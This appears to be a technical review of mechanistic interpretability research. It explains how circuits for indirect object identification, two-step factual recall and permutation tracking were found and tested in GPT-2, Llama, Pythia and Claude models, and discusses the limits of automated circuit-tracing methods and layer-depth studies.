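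Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that affect the answer directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on. They also removed heads by replacing a head's output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This average keeps information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name appears twice.

### From the repeated name to the answer

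Wang and colleagues found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. The table describes the classes for the prompt about Mary and John.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | records "John" at the next word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | the second "John" | the first "John" | marks "John" as repeated |
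| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | marks "John" as repeated |
| S-inhibition | 4 | the final "to" | the second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | the final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the final "to" | varies | mostly replaces missing name movers |

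These are 18% of the model's heads. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head only at the token positions where it matters.

Information about the repetition first appears at the second "John". There, duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", through the same K-composition with previous token heads as in small attention-only models. Copying that word would predict "went", but later heads instead use their output as a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where.

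At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) put an average attention weight of 0.51 on the second "John". They move information about the repetition to this position, where it changes the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched this connection, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The name movers normally give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed each name's vector through a head's OV circuit alone, as if the head attended only to that name. The name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers instead reliably lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident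 when it is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by giving these heads outputs from altered prompts. Let P be 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it points to the other name's position. Let T be 1 if the information about the name is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it concerns the other name in the sentence. The logit difference was then close to

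$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Across the six combinations, the formula's average error was about 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the formula predicted −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". An additive explanation therefore works well for these two signals, at least for averages over many prompts. Position has more than twice the effect of the name itself.

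### Testing the circuit as a whole

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads are enough by removing all the others. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They call this test faithfulness.

This test is weak. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers and three less clear-cut heads, differed from the full model by only 0.1. By this measure, it explains the model better than the full 26-head circuit does.

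The completeness test is harder to pass. Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared the two. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes, whereas the simpler circuit performed much worse than the full model. But there are 67 million possible sets, and when they searched for the worst ones, they found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

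The third test, minimality, checks whether the circuit includes unnecessary heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's contribution. Every head passed, but some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause mistakes. They tried texts with an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one about the gift. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so in only 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the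 model on these texts.

### When single effects do not add up

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking for name movers they had missed. They removed all three known name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the outputs of other heads in the last layers had changed. Some heads that had contributed little now raised the logit difference. The negative name movers lowered it less, and one of the negative name movers began to raise it.

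Path patching had shown that the three name movers have a large effect on the answer. This is compatible with the result of removing them, because path patching holds all other heads at their saved outputs, so a backup head can't compensate. It therefore measures what a head contributes when the model is intact, and that contribution can be large even when removing the head barely hurts the model's performance.

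Later papers call this compensation "self-repair". Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

Adding numbers to Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case of parts A and B shows how much the parts' individual effects can differ from their joint effect. Suppose A and B each write the number 3. In one model, a later step adds the two numbers but passes on at most 3, so either part alone is enough. In another model, the later step passes on only the amount above 3, so both parts are needed.

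| Parts left in | Output if either is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 |
| Only A | 3 | 0 |
| Only B | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either part is enough on its own, both look unimportant when removed one at a time. Their individual effects add up to 0, but removing both has an effect of 3. If both parts are needed, their individual effects add up to 6, but removing both has an effect of only 3.

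Testing pairs would reveal the redundancy here, but if three parts were interchangeable, testing them one at a time or in pairs would show no effect. Something like this happened with the MLPs in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed any one MLP other than the first, the model still did the task well. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, it could no longer do the task at all. Their circuit includes only attention heads, so it doesn't explain what those MLPs contribute.

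### Scoring every connection automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated it. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. One is intervention, which replaces one value at a time and measures the effect, so it requires a separate run for each part or connection. ACDC, an early automated method from 2023, works this way and discards connections with small effects.

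Gradient methods are much faster because they score all connections together. They save the values from two prompts, as in patching, and estimate the effect of replacing each one:

$$\text{score} = (\text{original value} - \text{replacement value}) \times \text{slope}$$

The slope is how fast the output changes when that value changes slightly. Edge attribution patching applies this idea to connections. In the example where either part is enough, A and B total 6, well above the limit of 3. A small change in either has no effect on the output, so the slope is 0 and both parts score 0.

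Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope while both values grow together from the replacement to the original, here from 0 to 3. The output grows for the first half of the way and then stays at 3, so the average slope is 0.5 and each part gets a score of 1.5. This is fairer, but each part also gets 1.5 in the model where both parts are needed, because there the output grows only in the second half. The two models get the same scores even though removing one part changes nothing in the first and destroys the behaviour in the second.

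The remaining methods learn a mask, a set of numbers that determine how much of each connection to keep. Training adjusts the mask so that the model still gives the right answer with as few connections as possible. Arora and colleagues' own method, MAttr, is one of these. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k connections with the highest scores, replaces most of the others with values from the second prompt, and adjusts the scores to improve the answer. This tests many connections together, but it still produces a single ranking, which can't show that either connection A or connection B would be enough.

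MAttr ranks first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark includes indirect object identification in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, along with arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It keeps the highest-scoring connections, from 0.1% to all of them, measures how much of the model's logit difference each selection preserves, and averages the results across selection sizes. MAttr scored 5.6 across the tasks and models, and the next best method scored 1.95.

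Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. Scores of 1.95 and 5.6 mean that the selected circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Arora and colleagues note that an excess at one size can also hide a failure at another, and that the average mostly reflects large circuits. Even a random ranking earns about 0.25 from the circuits that contain more than half of the connections. They therefore propose a second measure that counts how often the circuit favours the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. MAttr does well on both measures, so the methods have improved at finding connections that produce the right answer. The benchmark gives much less evidence about whether they have found all the connections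 the model uses.

A full account would require testing every combination of parts. As Arora and colleagues note, n parts have $2^n$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

### Finding the signal that a head reads

A connection in such a graph shows that head A affects head B, but not what passes between them. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for this in the weights of the head that reads. In GPT-2 small, a method called singular value decomposition splits each head's QK circuit into 64 simple terms. Leaving aside bias and scaling, the attention score becomes

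$$x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term multiplies the component along the direction $u_k$ at the attending position by the component along the direction $v_k$ at the attended position, and weights the product by $\sigma_k$.

For a given pair of tokens, most of these terms nearly cancel out. If the terms were 6, 4, 1, −0.5 and −1, for example, the last three would add up to −0.5, so the first two alone would give 10 instead of the true 9.5. In GPT-2 small, 20 terms or fewer were typically enough to approximate the score, and often two or three were. One previous token head mainly used a single term, while a duplicate token head used many, as one would expect of a head that has to check whether two words are the same in every respect. Few terms were also needed on ordinary text unrelated to the task.

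The head reads the few directions that remain. Since the residual stream is a sum of what earlier parts wrote, one can measure how much each earlier head wrote along these directions. The procedure needs only one run of the model on a single prompt.

Starting from the three name movers, Franco and Crovella traced these signals back through the model on 256 prompts and kept only the most frequent connections. The resulting trace included 69% of the heads in the 2022 circuit, and about half of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit. One of the other heads, in an early layer, attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds both a previous token head and an S-inhibition head. They also found dense connections in layers 7 to 9, which confirmed that the model has several routes to the same result.

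To test a connection, they removed only the signal from the earlier head's output. This typically changed the vector's length by less than 1%, but it made the model worse at the task for almost all the connections they tested. Doubling the signal made the model better. The effects of cutting several connections often added up when the connections were parallel, but often did not when they were in series, because cutting one link in a chain leaves little for another cut to disrupt.

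### Accounting for competition between tokens

Tokens compete for attention, so explaining one score doesn't fully explain where a head attends. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) define the problem more exactly. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier parts, and the fewest directions, such that removing what those parts wrote along those directions would have stopped the head from attending there.

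In the poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella replace the attention weight with a quantity they call relative attention, the score of one token minus the average score of the other n − 1 visible tokens:

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \ne j} s_{im}$$

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the relative attention to the first is 1.5. If the third score rises to 2, the relative attention to the first falls to 0.5, and its softmax weight would also fall. Relative attention is a plain sum, unlike a softmax weight, so one can divide it exactly among the earlier parts.

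But it also gives credit to parts that make no difference. With scores of 2, 1 and −5, the first token has a relative attention of 4 and a softmax weight of 0.73. A part that lowers the third score to −9 raises the relative attention to 6, but the weight stays at 0.73, because the third token's weight was already almost zero.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by going back to the real softmax weight. Its method, ACC++, treats every combination of an earlier part of the model and a direction as a possible signal. It ranks the signals by integrated gradients, then removes them in order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For this task, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended to all tokens equally. The removed signals are the explanation for the attention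 weight, and ACC++ then repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

This reduced the average graph for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small from 639 connections to 154. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, the average fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals now use a single direction.

Removing signals cumulatively also solves part of the redundancy problem. If two heads write the same signal and either is enough, the weight stays high after the first removal, so the method removes the second and includes both. However, the method calculates these removals from saved values without running the model again, so it can explain why a head attended to a token but can't predict whether a backup head would compensate if someone removed the signal from the running model.

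### One task, two mechanisms

In the 2022 prompts, the person who receives the object is named either first or second in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues described one circuit for both orders. Franco and colleagues traced each prompt separately and found that the graphs for GPT-2 small fall into two clear groups, one for each order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the graphs group by the wording of the sentence instead.

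In GPT-2 small, both groups use many of the same heads, but one of the name movers receives very different signals in each. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues' automatic method labels "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the right name comes first, this label can't apply to it, and the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

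This changes the 2022 account in two ways. Wang and colleagues had assumed that the keys of the right name contain little task-specific information because the name comes so early in the sentence, so they studied only the name movers' queries. The later traces show that earlier heads do prepare this name. The S-inhibition head's role also looks different. In this kind of prompt, the head steers the name mover away from "Jack" by directing its attention to the second name in the pair. That fits the earlier finding that position matters more than the name itself.

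The labels are less certain than the connections. A language model wrote each label from the texts where the signal was strongest, and a language model then judged whether the label fitted those texts better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the labels passed, but in Gemma 2 2B only 31% did. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a label only has to capture something about the signal.

Franco and colleagues also tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same heads in all four languages, but the signals between them partly depended on the language, and closely related languages shared more signals. The comparison covers only six pairs of languages, but it agrees with the result for the two name orders. In both cases, a diagram of heads and arrows would look much the same even though the heads exchange different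 information.

The MLPs remain the largest gap in the explanation. ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but it does not trace what caused the MLP to write it.

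## Two-step factual questions and the order of layers

In the indirect object task, the prompt contains the answer, and the model only has to pick it out and copy it. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must supply a fact from its weights. Some questions need two facts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person first works out that the state is Texas and then recalls its capital. If a model does the same, its layers should compute the two facts in that order.

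### When the subject reaches the last token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J recall single facts. For each model, the study used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. Each prompt had a subject, such as "Beats Music", and words that expressed a relation, such as "is owned by".

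The model makes its prediction at the last position. Geva and colleagues blocked that position from attending to chosen earlier ones, the same way the causal mask blocks attention to later ones. They did this in a window of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model.

Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the relation words lowered it by 35 to 45% and had its largest effect in earlier layers, whether the relation came before or after the subject in the sentence. Each blocked window covered many layers because information blocked in one layer could already have passed in an earlier one. A wide window makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

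Before the last position reads from the subject, the model adds information to the vector at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues multiplied this vector by the model's final matrix to see which tokens scored highest. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP layers at the subject's last token cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

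The answer is usually not near the top of these words. Its average rank was about 1,000 just before an attention layer wrote it to the last position as the top token. At least one attention layer wrote the answer this way in 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, and at least one MLP layer did in 31%. Geva and colleagues conclude that early MLPs gather facts about the subject, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads then extract the fact that fits the relation. Their readings of the vectors are approximate, especially in early layers, because they use the final matrix, which is meant for the last layer's output.

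Other models may rely on different components to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but finds that attention matters more than MLPs for recalling facts in models based on Qwen.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have learned a direct association between the two cities, so the right answer alone is no evidence of an intermediate step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looked for such a step inside the model.

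Lindsey and colleagues approximated the model's MLP layers with a network of 30 million features and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on this prompt. They then removed the weaker connections and manually grouped features with related meanings. The graph includes error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Because it uses frozen attention patterns, it shows what information moved between positions but not why, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*.

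In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, with some help from the word "state". Features for "capital" separately activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital groups raise the probability of "Austin". But the graph also contains a link that bypasses Texas, from "Dallas" to features that promote "Austin".

The graph describes the approximate model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model's top answers were Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). It still named a state capital, but no longer the right one. They then suppressed the Texas features and added features for another place, taken from a similar prompt about a city there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

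| City in the other prompt | Features added | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas in every case, so a memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain why the model now answered "Sacramento". Later parts of the model must be able to use the place features to find a capital. The changed answer is good causal evidence for the two-step route.

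The experiment does not show how much each route contributes to the normal answer, "Austin", which has a probability of 98%. It pushed the Texas features well below zero and made the new features stronger than usual, which could easily overwhelm a direct route that matters on the unaltered prompt. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning here. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas case shows that a production model can take an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

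### When the first step finishes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 prompts to look for intermediate steps. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a prompt if the model gave the same answer to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

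To find out at which layers the vector at "Imagine" represents John Lennon, Biran and colleagues used a second prompt that gets the model to describe an inserted vector. This prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, "x". They replaced the vector at "x" with the one from "Imagine" and checked whether the model wrote about John Lennon. They repeated this for every layer, and used the same method to look for Yoko Ono in the vectors at the end of the original prompt.

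The table shows the average layer at which each answer first appeared, for questions that the model answered correctly.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer, at "Imagine" | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

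In every model, the intermediate answer appeared earlier on average. The method found it in only 46 to 75% of these questions, so the two averages cover partly different prompts, and the small gap for Llama 3 70B is weak evidence by itself. Tests that included blocking attention between the two positions showed information passing from one to the other in at least 78% of the questions, mostly in the middle layers.

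Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. They suspected that the intermediate answer, such as John Lennon, appeared too late, after the layers that could have supplied facts about him. This would make sense if the model relies mainly on early MLPs to gather such facts, as Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed, compared with 8.9 when it succeeded. But the delay was tiny in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

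Biran and colleagues tested this more directly with "back-patching". They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then let the model continue. With the best choice of layers for each question, this corrected 32% to 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the position.

These figures are upper limits on what the method could achieve in practice, because a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a question counted if any one pair succeeded. Still, at the last token in Llama 2 13B, successes were most common when the vector came from an upper layer and went into a lower one, as the theory predicts. Back-patching also gives the model extra layers of computation, so a correction could mean either that the late layers lacked the necessary facts or that the model had run out of layers.

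### Learning two, three and four steps

Researchers can tell whether a model lacks a fact or fails to carry out a step by training it on facts they invented. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, with models built like GPT-2 small. The larger of their two invented worlds had 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". Training included every individual fact and some of the possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used other questions, so the models had to combine facts in ways they had not seen.

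| Steps | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

With half as many training questions, accuracy was 4.9% for three steps and 6.3% for four. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in required data as exponential. Three points are weak evidence for this, particularly as 20,000 was the smallest number of questions they tried for two steps. A further experiment makes the claim more plausible. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for four steps. The number of facts to combine was the same, so the difficulty came mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations.

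Teaching the model easier questions first reduced the number of training questions it needed for four steps from 2,000,000 to 100,000. Mixing the same easier questions into the training data from the start helped much less.

The trained four-step model carried out the steps in order across its layers. Probes could identify all the intermediate people from the vector at the last token. Yao and colleagues then replaced that vector with one from a question in which only one of these people was different. Changing the first person had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered in successively deeper layers. This is stronger evidence for a chain than the evidence from the Llama and Pythia models, because the experiment altered each intermediate result separately.

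Yao and colleagues also report that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. They prove a lower bound for k steps, assuming that the attention pattern does not depend on which person the question is about:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

Here L is the number of layers, p the bits of precision, d the vector size and H the number of heads. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, the product in the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound would allow a single layer to handle four steps. The experiments therefore support the claim that such a model needs several layers for this task much better than the theorem does. The bound also covers only the hardest sets of relations, since some sets have shortcuts.

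### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

If models generally reason in steps, harder questions should use more layers, and later layers should depend on what earlier ones computed. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested both predictions in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and repeated their main experiments on other Llama and Qwen models. Most of the tests used ten school-level maths problems, because earlier studies had found that removing layers harms models' performance most on maths.

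They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. If layer l normally adds $c_l$ and adds $\bar c_l$ after the skip, the effect is

$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar c_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) after the skip, the change has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the effect is 3/5, or 0.6. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect over all positions and problems to avoid missing a dependence that mattered only occasionally.

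Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' contributions substantially. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the prediction about as much. The late layers therefore do useful work, but largely independently of each other. In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Apart from a few layers near the top, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, so later tokens made almost no use of what these layers had computed at earlier positions.

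The later layers mostly adjust the prediction. When Csordás and colleagues applied the final matrix after every layer, the five most likely tokens began to match the model's final choices around the middle layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a similar process in which early layers favour common words and later layers use the context to revise that guess. They also found that the first token of a longer factual answer needs more layers than the rest.

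Answering harder questions did not rely more on later layers. For each question, Csordás and colleagues calculated the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affected later tokens. This average did not rise with the number of steps in factual questions or the difficulty of maths problems, in samples of 20 questions per level.

They also erased individual tokens' vectors in Llama 3.1 8B to see up to which layer the model still needed them. In a multi-step sum, all the numbers mattered equally until about the middle layer. If the model worked step by step, it should need the numbers for the last step in deeper layers than those for the first. The result for their example of a two-step factual question was less clear, though the second half of the layers again contributed little.

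Csordás and colleagues tested whether a bigger model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors in Qwen 2.5 14B from those in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of each model. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers.

The flat results for Llama and Qwen depend on training and are not a general property of transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was clearer in a design that reuses the same layers, and when the model did not also have to predict the wording of the question. This fits the orderly four-step models of Yao and colleagues, whose training data was full of questions that required such steps.

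Follow-up work mostly agrees with the results for pretrained models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers a model uses effectively stays roughly constant as models grow. Neither harder tasks nor training models to write out long chains of reasoning raised it. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the skipping test on models of protein sequences, with up to 15 billion parameters. Skipping later layers again had weak effects on the layers after them, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. But in models that do not generate sequences from left to right, some early layers also had weak effects, so not every model divides into a first half with strong effects and a second half with weaker ones.

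### Running layers at the same time

If late layers barely depend on each other, a model should tolerate running them all at once. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, using the 32-layer Llama 2 7B without any retraining. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be what two neighbouring layers add to the residual stream x. The normal and the parallel output are

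$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + f_1(x) + f_2(x)$$

In the parallel version, the second layer can't read what the first one wrote, though both contributions still reach the layers above. These are the results for text from a large general collection:

| Change to the model | Successive steps left | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 in random order | 32 | 9.1 |
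| Layers 17 to 27 in parallel | 23 | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 19 | 9.1 |

Running layers 17 to 27 together raises perplexity by 3.1 points, an increase of half. The model still works, which would be hard to explain if each of these layers relied on the one before. But the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 16% to 11%, so the order of these layers clearly still matters for some predictions. Pairing neighbours preserves most of the order, which may be why Calvo González and colleagues could apply it to so many more layers with about the same rise in perplexity. Groups of three worked less well than pairs.

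An average over ordinary text also gives little weight to the cases where layer order is most likely to matter. Much of the text is predictable words, so a model could lose the ability to answer two-step questions with little change in its perplexity. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies found models remarkably robust to skipping, swapping or parallelizing layers on most tasks, but not on maths.

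These results are compatible with an ordered route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. In five of the six models that Biran and colleagues studied, the final answer appeared on average before the middle layer, and in the sixth, Llama 2 7B, just after it. So both steps happen mostly in the part of the network where Csordás and colleagues found that layers build on each other. The late layers can then raise the probability of "Austin" in almost any order, because they are refining an answer that is already there. Also, a few layers that pass on one intermediate result would hardly change an average over all 80 layers.

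A sequential explanation can therefore be true of one route on one prompt without describing the whole forward pass. The Texas experiment supports a claim about the order of two intermediate results, but the shortcut from "Dallas" operates in parallel with them, and many other layers do work that depends on neither result. Evidence for longer chains has to come from tasks where the model must track many successive changes and where a direct association between the first and last items is much less likely to give the right answer.

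## Permutations and boxes: tasks that unfold step by step

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of three cups and shuffles the cups. The ball's final position depends on every move, so a viewer seems to have to follow them all to find it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on a formal version of this game to find out how the models follow the moves.

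Each move is a permutation, a fixed way of rearranging a row of objects. The model reads a list of moves and must give the order of the objects after each one. Li and colleagues used rows of three objects, which have 6 possible orders, and rows of five, which have 120. The five-object version matters because many other step-by-step tasks can be converted into it, such as simulating a simple machine or evaluating a logical formula.

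### Eight moves in three rounds

Suppose the cups start in the order ABC. Let L swap the left two cups and R swap the right two, and let the moves be L, R, L, L, R, L, R, L. Following them one at a time gives

$$ABC \to BAC \to BCA \to CBA \to BCA \to BAC \to ABC \to ACB \to CAB$$

This takes eight steps, or seven if we start from the result of the first move. But we can also combine neighbouring moves without knowing where the cups are at that point. L followed by R always sends the leftmost cup to the right end, whichever cup it is. The table shows what each group of moves would do to cups in the order ABC.

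| Round | Groups of moves and their effect on ABC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2: BCA; 3–4: ABC; 5–6: CAB; 7–8: CAB |
| 2 | 1–4: BCA; 5–8: BCA |
| 3 | 1–8: CAB |

Three rounds give the same answer. They contain four, two and one combinations, so the total work hasn't changed, but the combinations within a round don't depend on each other. A list of 100 moves needs seven rounds, and a list of 1,000 needs ten.

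This is a standard method in parallel computing called a prefix scan. Yau, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* that it matches the left-to-right result as long as the operation is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't matter. Subtraction isn't associative, because (8 − 4) − 2 is 2 but 8 − (4 − 2) is 6. Combining permutations is associative, even though their order matters. R followed by L turns ABC into CAB, while L followed by R turns it into BCA.

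A transformer could carry out one round per layer. Let $c_l(t)$ be the combined move stored at position t after layer l. With the earlier move written on the left, each layer joins two neighbouring stretches of the list:

$$c_l(t) = c_{l-1}\big(t-2^{l-1}\big)\, c_{l-1}(t)$$

At position 8, the first layer covers moves 7 and 8, the second covers moves 5 to 8, and the third covers all eight.

### Four algorithms and their traces

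Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm and compare it with three others. The sequential algorithm applies one more move in each layer, so the order after move t is available only at layer t.

The parallel algorithm finds every state in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. Such an algorithm exists for three objects, where tracking swaps modulo 2 and rotations modulo 3 is enough. Computer scientists expect that none exists for five objects.

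The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the whole list, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. A model can do this by counting the odd moves in any order. The example above has eight swaps, an even number, so the answer must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The algorithm then works in rounds, like the associative algorithm, to find which of the three is correct.

To tell these algorithms apart, Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They changed only the first move in a list, ran the model on the altered list, and at one layer replaced the vectors at all positions up to some point with those from the original list. This restores the original answer only if the replaced positions include the one that carries the first move's effect at that layer. In the associative algorithm with eight moves, that is position 2 after the first layer, 4 after the second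 and 8 after the third. After the second layer, replacing the first four positions would therefore restore the answer, but replacing only the first three would have no effect.

They also trained probes to read the current order, or just its parity, from the vector at each position. The algorithms predict these results:

| Algorithm | How far the replaced stretch must reach | What probes can read |
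|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one position further per layer | states of lists one move longer per layer |
| Parallel | the first position in early layers, then suddenly the last | all states after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | twice as far per layer | states of lists twice as long per layer |
| Parity-associative | twice as far per layer, but after the early layers this restores everything except the parity | parity after a few layers, states as in the associative algorithm |

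### What the trained models learned

Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, and a million lists of 100 moves. Li and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia. Some models matched the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one, even when two training runs differed only in the order of the data. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm.

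Unsurprisingly, the models didn't use the sequential algorithm, which would take about 100 layers at one move per layer. That they didn't use the parallel algorithm either is more informative, because a fixed-depth method exists for three objects and the models still worked in rounds.

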